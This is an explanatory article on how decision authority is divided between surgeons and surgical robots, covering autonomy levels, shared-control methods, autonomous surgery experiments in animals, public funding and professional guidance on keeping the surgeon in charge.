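# Who Decides in Robotic Surgery: Dividing Authority Between Surgeons and Machines

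## The surgeon's authority, surgical robots and levels of autonomy

In robotic surgery, a powered, computer-controlled device moves instruments, a camera or a cutting tool in or on a patient. With most surgical robots, the surgeon moves hand controls and the robot copies the movement, usually on a smaller scale, without making any decisions itself. A few robots plan a cut, or make one while the surgeon watches. Decision authority is the recognised right to choose what is done next in an operation, and to stop or overrule others. As robots do more of the planning and cutting, hospitals have to fit them into the existing arrangement of that authority.

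### Authority without a robot

A surgeon, one or more assistants, nurses and an anaesthetist share the work of an ordinary operation. The chain of authority determines who may give, refuse and overrule instructions, and the responsible surgeon is at the top of it for the operation itself. The American College of Surgeons, the main professional body for US surgeons, set out that position after news reports of surgeons starting a second operation before finishing the first. According to the American Hospital Association (2016), the College's rule makes the primary attending surgeon "personally responsible for the patient's welfare throughout the operation". That surgeon should generally stay in the operating suite or be immediately available.

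The rule applies to a named person, whoever holds the instruments. A trainee may do most of the cutting while the attending surgeon, the fully qualified doctor in charge of the case, answers for it. The rule is looser for care before and after the operation. The American College of Surgeons accepts in its *Statement of Principles Underlying Surgeon Responsibility Toward the Patient* (2026), a revision of a 1996 text, that in many practices one surgeon does not personally take part at every point.

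The anaesthetist is responsible for keeping the patient unconscious, breathing and stable, and chooses the drugs, fluids and ventilator settings that do so. The surgeon does not direct those choices. Their responsibilities overlap when the work of one endangers the work of the other. In keyhole surgery, for example, the team inflates the abdomen with carbon dioxide to make room for the instruments. If the pressure slows the patient's heart dangerously, the anaesthetist tells the surgeon to let the gas out, and the surgeon is expected to comply.

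Other members of the team have the narrower power to halt an operation. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, has for two decades required three safeguards against operating on the wrong patient or body part, according to its *Right Patient, Right Care*: verification beforehand, a mark on the site, and a time-out just before the first incision, when the team confirms the patient, the site and the procedure. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist includes similar checks before anaesthesia, before the incision and before the patient leaves the room. Anyone present who notices a discrepancy can speak up, and the operation should wait until the team has resolved it. Even in surgery without robots, a nurse can therefore halt a case without having any right to decide what happens instead.

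### Kinds of robot, and how common they are

The most familiar surgical robots work by teleoperation, in which the robot copies the hand movements of a surgeon at a console. The leading example is the da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive. The console is usually in the same room as the patient, but it can be in another city, an arrangement called telesurgery. By contrast, engineers or surgeons program orthopaedic robots to perform parts of the procedure, such as shaping bone for an artificial knee. In spinal surgery, according to *Robot-assisted spinal surgery*, most established systems hold or constrain a guide while the surgeon drills and inserts the screws. Other robots steer catheters through blood vessels, drive a thin scope into the lung, or cut away prostate tissue with a jet of water along a path the surgeon has mapped.

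Surgeons performed more than 3.1 million da Vinci operations in 2025, by Intuitive's own count in *20 Million Patients Benefit from da Vinci Surgery Globally* (2026). The installed base had reached 12,094 systems by 30 September 2026, and Intuitive (2026) reported about 14% more da Vinci procedures in the quarter ending that day than a year earlier.

Robotic surgery has spread unevenly. England had 70,000 robot-assisted operations in 2023/24, according to NHS England's *Millions to benefit from NHS robot drive* (2025), and robots assisted in one in five keyhole operations. The health service projects nine in ten within ten years, a forecast it published alongside a plan to expand the technology. In France, *Robotic surgery in France* put the robotic share at 15.6% of keyhole operations in selected specialties in 2021 and 2022. Adoption can be much faster for individual procedures. *Procedure-specific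 outcomes of robotic versus laparoscopic Roux-en-Y gastric bypass and biliopancreatic diversion* reports that the robotic share of gastric bypasses in a large registry of weight-loss surgery rose from 8.6% in 2015 to 44.0% in 2024. At one veterans' hospital in Los Angeles, surgeons removed their first gallbladder with a robot in 2016 and by 2022 were removing every gallbladder that way, according to *The robotic era*. This shows that a department can give up the older technique within six years, though one hospital is weak evidence about others.

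### Six levels of autonomy

A level of autonomy measures how much of the planning, choosing and acting a robot does without a human. Most later writers use the scale from *Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017), an editorial in *Science Robotics*. Car engineers already had agreed levels for automated driving and medicine had none, so the editorial offered six, from 0 to 5, as "one possible framework".

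Gallbladder removal illustrates the scale. The surgeon lifts the gallbladder, clears the tissue around the small duct and artery that join it, clips and cuts both, peels the organ off the liver and takes it out. The main danger is clipping the wrong duct. The gallbladder's duct runs close to the main bile duct, which drains the liver, and a surgeon who mistakes one for the other can injure the patient for life. The definitions divide the work of this operation roughly as follows.

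| Level | Who picks the target | Who plans | Who moves the instruments | Who stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon, through the robot | Surgeon, by ceasing to move |
| 1, robot assistance | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon, while the robot guides the hand or resists entry to a forbidden zone | Surgeon, by ceasing to move |
| 2, task autonomy | Surgeon marks the duct and the clip positions | Surgeon | Robot places the clips | Surgeon, by interrupting |
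| 3, conditional autonomy | Robot proposes, surgeon approves | Robot proposes one or more plans, surgeon approves or selects | Robot | Surgeon, by interrupting, perhaps without watching closely |
| 4, high autonomy | Robot, under supervision | Robot, under supervision | Robot | Supervising surgeon, or the robot when it is too uncertain |
| 5, full autonomy | Robot | Robot | Robot | Robot, with no human needed |

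The surgeon's control is continuous up to level 1, where the robot moves only when the surgeon's hand moves, and becomes discrete at level 2, where the surgeon starts a task and the robot finishes it. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the surgeon indicates where a row of stitches should run, then monitors the robot as it sews and steps in as needed.

At level 3 the machine also starts to supply the plan. The surgeon still chooses among strategies or approves the one offered, but under the editorial's definition the robot can then perform the task "without close oversight". The editorial compares a level 4 robot to a resident, a trainee who operates under an attending surgeon's supervision. A level 5 robot would do an entire operation alone, which the editorial described as science fiction. Nobody has built one since, according to *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic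 surgery*, a review from July 2026.

Researchers apply the scale inconsistently, even to the most common machines. Yang and colleagues put teleoperation at level 0 because the robot's output is simply the motion the surgeon wanted. *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, by Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, does the same and places the da Vinci there. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a review from January 2026, grades most commercial systems 0. Other writers reserve level 0 for operations with no robot and start teleoperation at level 1.

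Bone-milling robots are harder to grade. The surgeon validates a plan, then watches as the robot cuts the bone to match. *Surgery 4.0*, a review from August 2026, calls this level 4, because the robot acts on tissue by itself under supervision. A count of American robots, described below, puts a robot of this kind at level 3, because its software draws up the plan and the surgeon approves it. A distinction from Attanasio and colleagues helps explain the disagreement. An *automatic* system follows a predictable course and handles only small variations, whereas an *autonomous* one can replan when conditions change substantially. A robot that mills bone along a fixed path does much of its work without a human hand but depends heavily on a human plan, so its level depends on whether the grader is considering how the cut is made or how it is planned.

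### The count of cleared robots

The best census of surgical robots that hospitals can buy covers the United States. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) searched the databases of the US medical device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for surgical robots it cleared from 2015 to 2023. They screened 37,981 records, found 49 distinct robots and graded each by its most advanced capability.

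| Level | Robots | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 86% |
| 2 | 4 | 8% |
| 3 | 3 | 6% |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | 0% |

The three level 3 robots mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles for transplant. All three tasks are narrow, and none resembles removing an organ from a crowded abdomen.

Lee and colleagues, like some others, start teleoperation at level 1, and their definition of a surgical robot excluded level 0, so much of the 86% would drop to level 0 on Yang's original scale. They also counted models rather than operations. A da Vinci system that surgeons use millions of times a year counts the same as a hair-transplant robot, so the share of robotic operations done at the lowest levels is probably even higher. Fifteen of the 49 models first reached the market before 2015 and are included because the FDA later cleared an expanded version.

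The count is also out of date, because it ended in December 2023 and the regulator has cleared more robots since. *CMR, Medtronic secure FDA nod for robotic surgical systems* (Alexander, 2025) reports the clearance of two console systems, Medtronic's Hugo and CMR Surgical's Versius Plus. Reviewers still rely on the count because no newer one has replaced it. *The robotic PIANO*, a review from October 2026, uses the same 2015 to 2023 period to describe the autonomy of cleared robots.

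### What a level leaves open

The scale measures which functions a machine performs, but not who has the right to overrule whoever is performing them. A technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, grades a medical machine's autonomy by four functions, which *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* lists as generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. Lee and colleagues separate their levels by the same four functions, each of which a person or a machine can perform.

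Surgical trainees show the difference between autonomy and authority. A senior resident may plan and perform a whole gallbladder removal, which is a high degree of autonomy, but the attending surgeon can still order the resident to stop. If that resident operates a robot from its console, the robot is at level 0, and the attending is still in charge even though the resident controls the robot's movements. At the other end of the scale, Lee and colleagues' definition of level 5 still allows the surgeon to intervene, although the robot must be able to manage without intervention. Authority also stays the same when one reviewer grades a bone-milling robot 3 and another grades it 4.

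Designers therefore have to settle authority separately. *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery* (2026) describes an assistant at levels 2 to 3 that suggests movements, watches the tissue and carries out small manoeuvres. The paper adds the condition that the surgeon chooses the tasks, can override or stop the machine at any time and keeps ultimate authority. *The robotic PIANO* likewise recommends declaring the override rights for every automated function and the kind of supervisor accountable for it, along with its operating conditions, failure modes and plan for handing over control.

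The level of autonomy affects how much control the surgeon's authority gives in practice. Yang and colleagues wrote that at levels 1 to 4 the treating physician is still in control "to a significant extent". This is clearly true at level 1, because the robot cannot proceed without the surgeon, but at level 3 or 4 it depends on whether the surgeon is paying attention and sees an error in time.

### Terms for supervision and its failures

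Engineers describe a supervisor as being in or on the control loop, the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. With a *human in the loop*, the machine may act only after a person approves or performs the step. With a *human on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. A surgeon can have both roles in one operation, in the loop when approving the position of each clip and on the loop while the robot closes it.

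A *takeover* is the moment when a human resumes direct control from a robot, whether as planned or in an emergency. The surgeon may then continue to use the robot by teleoperation. In a *conversion*, the team stops using the robot and finishes the operation by conventional keyhole or open surgery.

Two kinds of error can keep a supervisor from intervening when needed. *Automation complacency* is reduced monitoring of a system because it has usually worked. A surgeon who has watched a robot place several hundred clips correctly may look less closely at the next one. *Automation bias* is following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a surgeon might accept software's suggestion to clip the main bile duct despite the visible anatomy, or overlook a bleeding vessel because no alert appeared. A surgeon can make this second error even while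 looking straight at the screen, by giving the machine's answer too much weight.

*Deskilling* is a clinician's loss of an ability through lack of practice. *Never-skilling* is the failure to acquire the ability in the first place, a risk for surgeons who train after a machine has taken over the task. In 2017, Yang and colleagues wrote that as robots improved, specialists would shift towards diagnosis and decision-making, and their dexterity and basic surgical skills might decline. A surgeon whose skills had declined would keep the right to take over from the robot but might no longer be able to finish the operation by hand.

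## How control is divided between surgeon and robot during an operation

Engineers have developed several ways for a surgeon and a robot to share control of an operation. They differ in what the surgeon sets, what the robot decides, and what the surgeon has to do to stop it. Hospitals mostly use the ones that leave the fewest decisions to the robot. In *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, Nordqvist (2026) writes that the open question is which individual tasks machines will take on first.

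### Teleoperation

At the console of a da Vinci robot, the surgeon sees a magnified three-dimensional view from a camera inside the patient. The computer measures the position of the two hand controls many times a second and moves the instruments to match. The surgeon chooses every movement, including where to cut and how fast, and the computer only alters the movement before the instruments carry it out.

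The robot scales down the surgeon's hand movements by a ratio the surgeon picks. At 3 to 1, a hand movement of 3 centimetres moves the instrument tip 1 centimetre, which makes fine stitching easier. The robot also filters out tremor, which Coste, Barbot and Chevalier, in *Clinical Evaluation of Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Systems*, list among the proposed benefits of surgical robots. A healthy hand trembles roughly 8 to 12 times a second, while deliberate movements are usually much slower, so the software passes on the slow part of the signal and removes most of the fast part. It can't distinguish a very quick deliberate flick from tremor and smooths both, so the engineers who chose the cut-off have made a small decision on the surgeon's behalf.

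A da Vinci robot has no task of its own, so its instruments stop moving when the surgeon's hands do. A foot pedal disconnects the hand controls so that the surgeon can shift to a more comfortable position without moving the instruments, and a sensor in the viewer locks the instruments when the surgeon's head moves away. The surgeon can also press an emergency stop button.

Newer features give the surgeon more information without changing this. Nordqvist reports that Intuitive announced European clearance in September 2026 for force feedback on the da Vinci 5, which lets the surgeon feel some of the force between instrument and tissue. Other teleoperated robots do make some movements that nobody commands. University of Utah Magazine's *U Team Creates Robot to Revolutionize Retinal Surgery* describes an eye robot that sits on the patient's head in a helmet. The surgeon uses a stylus to control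 every movement relative to the eye, in steps as small as a thousandth of a millimetre, while the robot automatically compensates for movements of the head. The device is not yet approved for human use, so the researchers tested it on a pig's eye mounted in goggles in front of a volunteer's eye.

### Boundaries that resist the surgeon's hand

With the Mako, an orthopaedic robot made by the American company Stryker, the surgeon and the robot hold the same saw. Coste and colleagues call such robots co-manipulated. They found ten robots on the American or European market that use some machine learning and work closely with a surgeon, and six were co-manipulated.

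Before a knee replacement, software builds a model of the patient's joint from a scan, and the surgeon chooses the size and position of the implant. These choices determine how much bone to remove. In the operating room, the surgeon pins trackers to the bones so the system can track the leg. The surgeon can adjust the plan after testing how the joint moves. The surgeon then guides the saw by hand and can stop it by releasing the trigger. The robotic arm moves freely inside the planned region, but its motors push back at the edge.

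Engineers call such a limit a virtual fixture. In its simplest textbook form, the robot splits the velocity that the surgeon's hand commands into a part along the allowed direction and a part across it, and shrinks the second part:

*robot's velocity = component along the allowed direction + c × component across it*, with *c* between 0 and 1.

Suppose the surgeon pushes a tool at 10 mm/s, about 37 degrees away from the planned line. The tool would then move at 8 mm/s along the line and 6 mm/s across it. With *c* at 0.25, the robot leaves the motion along the line unchanged and cuts the motion across it to 1.5 mm/s. The tool now moves at about 8.1 mm/s, only 11 degrees off the line. After half a second it has strayed 0.75 mm, where an unguided tool would have strayed 3 mm. Setting *c* to 1 removes the guidance, and setting it to 0 prevents the tool from leaving the line. A boundary like the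 Mako's works the same way, but only at the edge of the region and only on outward movement, so the surgeon can always pull the saw back in.

The value of *c* also determines whether the surgeon can overrule the guide by hand. At 0.25, a surgeon who keeps pushing for four seconds will end up 6 mm off the line, so the guide slows a deliberate departure without preventing it. At 0, the surgeon has to change the plan, switch the boundary off or put the saw down. If the plan is wrong or a tracker has slipped, the surgeon may see the correct cut and still meet resistance, and a hard boundary will hold them to the plan they chose earlier.

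In a commercial robot, the manufacturer normally sets how stiff the boundary is. The Mako's motors respond with force, so its control law differs from the formula above. Surgeons have few ways to check how such systems work internally. Coste and colleagues complain that makers and researchers disclose too little about how these robots work, and found that 70% of the manufacturers did not explicitly mention using machine learning.

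### Blended control

A virtual fixture restricts the surgeon's command. In blended control, the robot also has a command of its own, and the instrument follows a weighted average of the two:

*u = αh + (1 − α)r*

Here *h* is the velocity the surgeon's hand commands, *r* is the velocity the robot's software computes, *u* is the instrument's resulting velocity, and α is the surgeon's share of control, between 0 and 1. The system is ordinary teleoperation when α = 1, and the robot acts alone when α = 0.

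Suppose the surgeon moves a needle to the right at 4 mm/s while the software, aiming at a different spot, computes 2 mm/s to the left. With α at 0.75, the needle moves right at 2.5 mm/s, and the robot feels slightly sluggish to the surgeon. With α at one third, the needle stays still. With α at 0.25, the surgeon still has a quarter of the control in this formula, but the needle moves left at 0.5 mm/s, against the surgeon's hand.

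Blending also changes how the surgeon stops the robot. On the da Vinci, keeping the hand still is enough. With blending, a still hand makes *h* zero, but the instrument continues at (1 − α)*r*. In the example with α at 0.75, the needle drifts left at 0.5 mm/s. To stop it, the surgeon would need a separate control that sets α to 1 or cuts the robot's command. Averaging can also fail when two sensible plans conflict. If the surgeon steers left around a blood vessel and the software steers right, the average may go straight through the vessel.

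Three parties can set α. The designer can fix it in advance, the surgeon can adjust it with a pedal or dial, or the software can change it from moment to moment, such as when the instrument nears a target or as its estimate of the surgeon's intent becomes more certain. Software control is the most flexible but gives the surgeon the least security, because the surgeon's share can fall without anyone requesting it. Alternatively, the surgeon and robot can take turns. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a 2026 review, describes a system that divides a two-handed training exercise, moving small objects between pegs, into subtasks that the human and the robot perform alternately, so α jumps between 1 and 0. This loses the smoothness of blending but makes clear whether the human or the robot is moving the instrument.

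### Carrying out an approved plan

The first engineers of surgical robots wanted machines that would operate by themselves. Coste and colleagues cite PROBOT, an early robot for cutting away prostate tissue, but note that robots that assist the surgeon's hand became widespread instead. A few current machines do operate by themselves, following a plan that a surgeon approves.

The AquaBeam treats an enlarged prostate with a high-pressure jet of water. The surgeon passes the instrument up the urethra, positions an ultrasound probe, and marks on the ultrasound image how deep the jet should cut at each point and which tissue it must spare. The robot then moves the jet along the marked contour while the surgeon watches the ultrasound and controls the jet with a foot pedal. The cutting usually takes a few minutes.

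The TSolution One, from the American company Think Surgical, mills bone for hip and knee implants. The surgeon plans the implant on a three-dimensional model made from a scan. In the operating room, the surgeon exposes the joint, fixes the leg to the robot and touches a series of points on the bone with a probe so the computer can line up the model with the leg. This step is called registration. The robot then mills the bone without anyone holding the cutter. The surgeon holds a control with a stop button, and the robot pauses by itself if the bone shifts too far.

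A knee replacement with this machine involves much the same decisions as one with the Mako, but the surgeon makes more of them in advance.

| Decision | Mako | TSolution One |
|---|---|---|
| Size and position of the implant | Surgeon, in the plan | Surgeon, in the plan |
| Where the cut must end | Follows from the plan | Follows from the plan |
| Path of the cutter up to that edge | Surgeon's hand, during the cut | Software, before the cut |
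| Speed and pressure | Surgeon's hand, during the cut | Software |
| Starting, pausing and stopping | Surgeon | Surgeon, and the robot if the bone moves |

Once the TSolution One touches bone, the surgeon can only let it continue, pause it or abandon the plan. The surgeon has lost no authority, since the robot is carrying out the surgeon's plan, but exercised most of it at a computer before the first cut. How well the surgeon controls the operation therefore depends on how carefully they check the plan and the registration. If registration places the bone 2 mm from its true position, the robot will make every cut 2 mm out of place while its screen shows a perfect result. A surgeon watching the milling might notice the error only by comparing the bone itself with the planned result.

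*Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) points out that planning software in orthopaedics and brain surgery gives other team members access to information before the operation starts. Colleagues can question a plan the day before, which they can't do with the surgeon's hand movements during the operation.

### Robots that choose their own actions

Bone is rigid, so a plan made from a scan still fits it during the operation. Bowel, liver and gallbladder stretch and slide when an instrument touches them, so a robot working on them has to keep choosing what to do next.

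The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) was the leading attempt at autonomous surgery before modern machine learning. In 2022 its developers used it to stitch together cut ends of bowel in live pigs by keyhole surgery. The software planned where each stitch should go, an operator chose one of its plans, and the robot sewed while tracking the tissue. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a newsletter article, says STAR combined geometric planning with a hand-written list of states and rules for moving between them. Each new task would have needed its own rules. STAR also needed a special camera and fluorescent markers on the tissue. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, work of this kind has shown that a supervised robot can match or beat experts on the precision and consistency of bowel stitches.

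#### The SRT-H experiment

SRT-H (Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer) learned from recordings instead. A team from Johns Hopkins University, Stanford and the company Optosurgical trained it by imitation learning, in which a neural network learns to reproduce human movements from camera images. *SRT-H* (2025), the team's paper in *Science Robotics*, describes a test with a research version of the da Vinci robot on eight pig gallbladders outside the body, none of which had been used in training.

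The test covered one phase of gallbladder removal, in which the surgeon clips and cuts the duct and the artery. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides this phase into 17 tasks. The robot first grasps the neck of the gallbladder. It then places three clips on the left-hand tube and cuts it. Returning to a starting position after each of these four actions counts as a separate task, which makes eight tasks for that tube. The robot then repeats the eight tasks on the right-hand tube.

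Two networks share the work:

- The high-level network looks at the five most recent camera frames every three seconds. It produces an instruction in words for the next task, such as placing the second clip on the left tube. It also produces a corrective instruction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a yes-or-no flag for whether a correction is needed.
- The low-level network receives one of those two instructions, depending on the flag, together with images from the main camera and from small cameras on the instruments. It generates about the next two seconds of movement.

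The team built in corrections because errors accumulate over a long procedure. A robot that performs each task correctly 98% of the time, and cannot repair a mistake, would complete all 17 tasks only about 71% of the time. To create the training data, two research assistants taught by a surgical resident recorded over 18,000 demonstrations on 34 organs, about 20 hours in all. Some demonstrations deliberately began from a bad position, such as a missed grasp, and showed how to recover.

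SRT-H completed all 17 tasks on all eight organs without human intervention. It corrected itself about six times per procedure, according to ZME Science. In one recorded case, the clip applier closed in on both tubes at once, and the high-level network redirected it to one. The robot still paused for people to load new clips and swap the clip applier for scissors, as a nurse would. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that, in a preliminary comparison, the robot moved less and more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took nearly 41% longer.

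Eight successes out of eight are impressive for a procedure of this length, but eight trials are too few to rule out a failure rate that no hospital would accept. A robot that failed on three organs in ten would still succeed on all eight about one time in seventeen. The organs also had no blood flow and did not move with breathing.

People had also made some of the hardest decisions before the robot started. Hansen and colleagues explain that, for the training recordings, humans first dissected the tissue until both tubes were clearly visible. That dissection is also a surgeon's chief protection against cutting the main bile duct by mistake. The researchers excluded about 10% of organs because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct. A third robotic arm held the organ nearly upright throughout, so the left-hand tube was typically the duct and the right-hand one the artery.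 SRT-H chose how to clip and cut the two tubes, but people had largely settled which two to cut beforehand, much as a surgeon's plan settles the cuts of a bone-milling robot.

#### Correcting a robot by speaking to it

Because the two networks communicate in words, a surgeon can give the low-level network an instruction in place of the high-level one, such as "move the right gripper away from me", and the low-level network turns it into movement. heise online's *Surgical robot performs gallbladder surgery independently* reports that experienced surgeons gave the robot spoken commands during the operation. That seems to conflict with the eight tests run without intervention. The commands were probably part of training, since the team also refined the high-level network with language corrections while the robot was running.

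Speech makes the robot easier to supervise, because the surgeon can hear or read what it is about to do and object in ordinary language. It gives less direct control than a da Vinci console, since the surgeon names a direction and a trained network decides how far and how fast to move. A spoken correction also takes a second or two, which is fast enough for a badly placed gripper but too slow for scissors that are already closing. The high-level network chose the right next task 97% of the time, but when it chose a correction from 18 kinds of movement, its choice matched the recorded human one 70% of the time. The system was evidently better at choosing the next task than at fixing errors, which is where a supervising surgeon would have most to add.

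### Live animals

Research groups moved quickly from excised organs to living tissue. The Chinese company Shanghai MicroPort MedBot operated on a 30-kilogram pig on 24 December 2025 and announced the result in January, according to The Daily Tribune's *Chinese Robot Makes History by Completing Autonomous Surgery Without Human Intervention*. Its Toumai robot, running an AI model called Neuron, clamped and cut the bile duct. According to Quast's *No Hands on Deck*, the company trained the model on 23,000 recorded operations, and the robot removed the gallbladder, completing 88% of the steps on the first attempt and the rest after adjusting. The system is not approved for use on humans.

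This test was harder than SRT-H's because the animal was breathing and could bleed, but it involved only one animal. At a first-attempt success rate of 88%, a phase as long as SRT-H's would include about two repeated steps. That figure means little without knowing which steps went wrong, because a gripper that misses its target can try again with little harm, while a cut in the wrong place cannot be undone.

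*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* describes a September 2026 experiment in which a network attempted to remove the appendix from four live rabbits. A team had trained the network on recordings of a surgeon using instruments fitted with sensors. It completed three of the operations. In each of those, it controlled the instruments for only 15 to 34 seconds, sending new commands five times a second, and used a heated cutting instrument for 3 to 5 of those seconds. The team believes this was the first time a learned system had activated such an instrument in a living animal.

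In the fourth rabbit, the robot's left arm was in an awkward position when the network was due to take over. Separate software that keeps the joints within their range aborted the run before the network had moved anything near tissue. Another check would have stopped the robot if an instrument had moved more than 5 mm from its pivot point at the incision, and the largest deviation that day was 0.84 mm. These checks do not depend on the network detecting its own mistakes, but they are crude, since the joints can stay within their range while an instrument cuts the wrong structure.

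Robots have done best on narrow tasks with a precise target. In January 2026, Bian, Deng and Li of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Beijing Institute of Technology published results for a robot that gives injections inside the eye, either under the retina or into one of its veins. It succeeded in all 60 injections in pig eyes outside the body and all 48 in live animals. Its positioning errors were about 80% smaller than those of a human hand and 55% smaller than those of a teleoperated robot, which implies that teleoperation alone had removed a little over half of the manual error. The robot improves accuracy but has little to decide about what the operation should achieve.

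The Chinese University of Hong Kong reports that its system pulled tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel in a live animal, using one general learning method rather than separate engineering for each task. All three are jobs an assistant might do while the surgeon continues the main dissection.

### Autonomy in patients

In patients, autonomous control has begun mostly with the camera. In keyhole surgery an assistant usually holds the camera, and a tired or inexperienced one can point it at the wrong place. On 8 September 2025 Ricardo Funke, chief of surgery at a clinic in Santiago, Chile, removed a patient's gallbladder without a human assistant, using equipment from the American company Levita Magnetics. The Express Tribune's *AI-guided cameras make solo surgery possible in Santiago* reports that software followed Funke's instruments and adjusted the camera angle. The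 surgeon can switch the automatic camera on or off, according to Xtalks' *AI in the OR*, and Levita was still awaiting regulatory clearance for it.

The surgeon in Santiago made every cut. A badly aimed camera does not directly harm tissue, but it can affect the operation because the surgeon can react only to what is in view. A camera that follows the instrument tips may miss bleeding at the edge of the field that a good human assistant would turn to look at. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* still calls the camera a natural place to begin, because automating it relieves the surgeon of routine work without replacing the surgeon's judgment.

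Researchers are also trying to make the camera respond to requests. In October 2026, *Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance* reported tests on a phantom, a physical model of the body, with ten attempts at each of six commands.

| Command | Successes out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Focus | 10 |
| Overview | 10 |
| Search for the instrument tip | 8 |
| Follow the instrument tip | 8 |
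| Level the horizon | 5 |
| Stop | 10 |

The perfect score for stopping is reassuring, but the stop command goes through the same trained network that moves the camera. If the network misinterprets the picture or the words, stopping could fail along with the other commands. That risk may be tolerable for a camera, but a robot holding scissors would also need a stop that bypasses the network, like the joint limits in the rabbit experiment or the button on a bone-milling robot.

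Eye surgeons have let a robot do part of the operating. ESCRS's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery*, from the European society of cataract surgeons, describes ten cases in October 2025 with a robot from Horizon Surgical. The surgeon, Dr Devgan, fully controlled the robot in five cases, and in the other five controlled some parts and only supervised others. Devgan called operations in which the surgeon only supervises "the holy grail for robotic cataract surgery" and compared them to a car driving on autopilot with a person watching. Cataract removal suits this approach better than most operations do because it is short, standardised and visible through the front of the eye.

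### Public money for full autonomy

The American government is funding robots that would operate without a surgeon's hand. Endovascular Today's *ARPA-H Funding Will Support Teams to Advance Robotics Stroke Interventions* (2026) reported on 12 August that the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a federal agency that funds ambitious medical research, had awarded contracts to seven teams. The agency has committed up to $175.3 million over five years, and each team must meet research milestones to keep its share.

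Most of the programme concerns thrombectomy, in which a specialist threads a thin tube through the blood vessels to the brain and pulls out the clot causing a stroke. Four teams, led by Siemens Healthineers, Philips, Magnendo and the University of California, San Diego, are building robots to do this. The software company Kitware will provide a common simulator for testing all four. Teams at Stanford and Berkeley are developing tiny untethered robots, one to break up and extract clots and the other to crawl through the sinuses and the fluid-filled spaces of the brain.

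The teams must show autonomous capabilities on a laboratory or biological model within 24 months. At 60 months, they must demonstrate complete operations without human control in realistic models, animals or human cadavers. The programme's milestones end in 2031, and none requires an operation on a living patient.

The case for full autonomy is stronger for thrombectomy than for gallbladder surgery. According to ARPA-H, only about 12% of the patients who need a thrombectomy receive one, and half of Americans live more than an hour from an advanced centre. A robot could treat patients at a local hospital that may have nobody trained in the procedure. In all the other arrangements, the person who can stop the robot could usually do the operation by hand. A doctor supervising the robot at such a hospital could stop it but might be unable to finish the procedure.

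## What professional guidelines say about who decides

Surgical colleges and medical associations nearly all give a doctor the final say when software or a robot takes part in treatment. The documents on this subject carry very different weight. Hospitals must follow government rules, and they normally follow a surgical college's formal guidance but can depart from it. A policy statement commits an association to a position and guides its lobbying, while drafts and opinion articles bind nobody. The most detailed account of how a surgeon should rank above a machine is an opinion article. China regulates robotic surgery through a binding catalogue, but uses it to restrict and track the hospitals that offer it.

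### Software proposes and the surgeon chooses

The opinion article is *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, which Granados, Dasgupta and colleagues, most of them in London, published in *Frontiers in Science* in May 2026. They expect operating teams to use AI in three steps:

1. AI models generate options for the next step of the operation. Each comes with the probability of a good outcome and a confidence interval, a range that shows how uncertain the estimate is.
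2. The surgeon selects an option, changes it if necessary, and carries it out.
3. The other members of the team receive instructions that follow from the surgeon's decision, with the information their own role requires.

Suppose a gallbladder is so inflamed that the surgeon can't identify the duct. The software estimates an 80% chance of a good outcome if the surgeon keeps dissecting, and a 75% chance if the surgeon removes only part of the gallbladder. If the 80% comes from 20 similar operations, of which 16 went well, its 95% confidence interval is about 58% to 92%. If the 75% comes from 400 operations, its interval is about 71% to 79%. A cautious surgeon could reasonably choose partial removal, because its estimate is much less likely to be badly wrong.

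The surgeon makes the choice in this scheme, but the software's designers strongly influence it by deciding what counts as a good outcome and which options the software evaluates. If those options don't include pausing to call a more experienced colleague, a surgeon under pressure may not think of it. The surgeon's right to modify an option helps only if the surgeon notices that something is missing.

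The scheme also assumes that the surgeon carries out the decision. For autonomous robots, Granados and colleagues expect surgeons to delegate one task at a time, depending on their experience, the patient and the complexity of the case. They imagine a robot that defers to the surgeon when it is uncertain and steps in when a task needs precision or repeatability. They don't say whether the surgeon would have to agree before the robot stepped in.

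### Reasons for keeping the surgeon in charge

Granados and colleagues say AI will almost certainly become better than surgeons at predicting outcomes during an operation, because it can analyse so much data at once. They still think hospitals are unlikely to rely on it alone for decisions, because liability is unclear, some cases are unusual, and surgeons understand the situation.

On liability, they worry that if AI makes decisions while people still work in the operating room, nobody will know whether to blame the human, the algorithm or the manufacturer for an error. This is a good reason to have a clear rule, but the rule doesn't have to name the surgeon, since lawmakers could make manufacturers answer for their software's decisions. Giving the surgeon the final choice doesn't remove the uncertainty either, because if the software left the safest option off its list, the manufacturer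 contributed to whatever the surgeon chose. In *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, a viewpoint on the American College of Surgeons' website, Jacobs (2026) still asks whether the surgeon, the hospital, the manufacturer or the programmer is accountable when an AI-driven system does harm.

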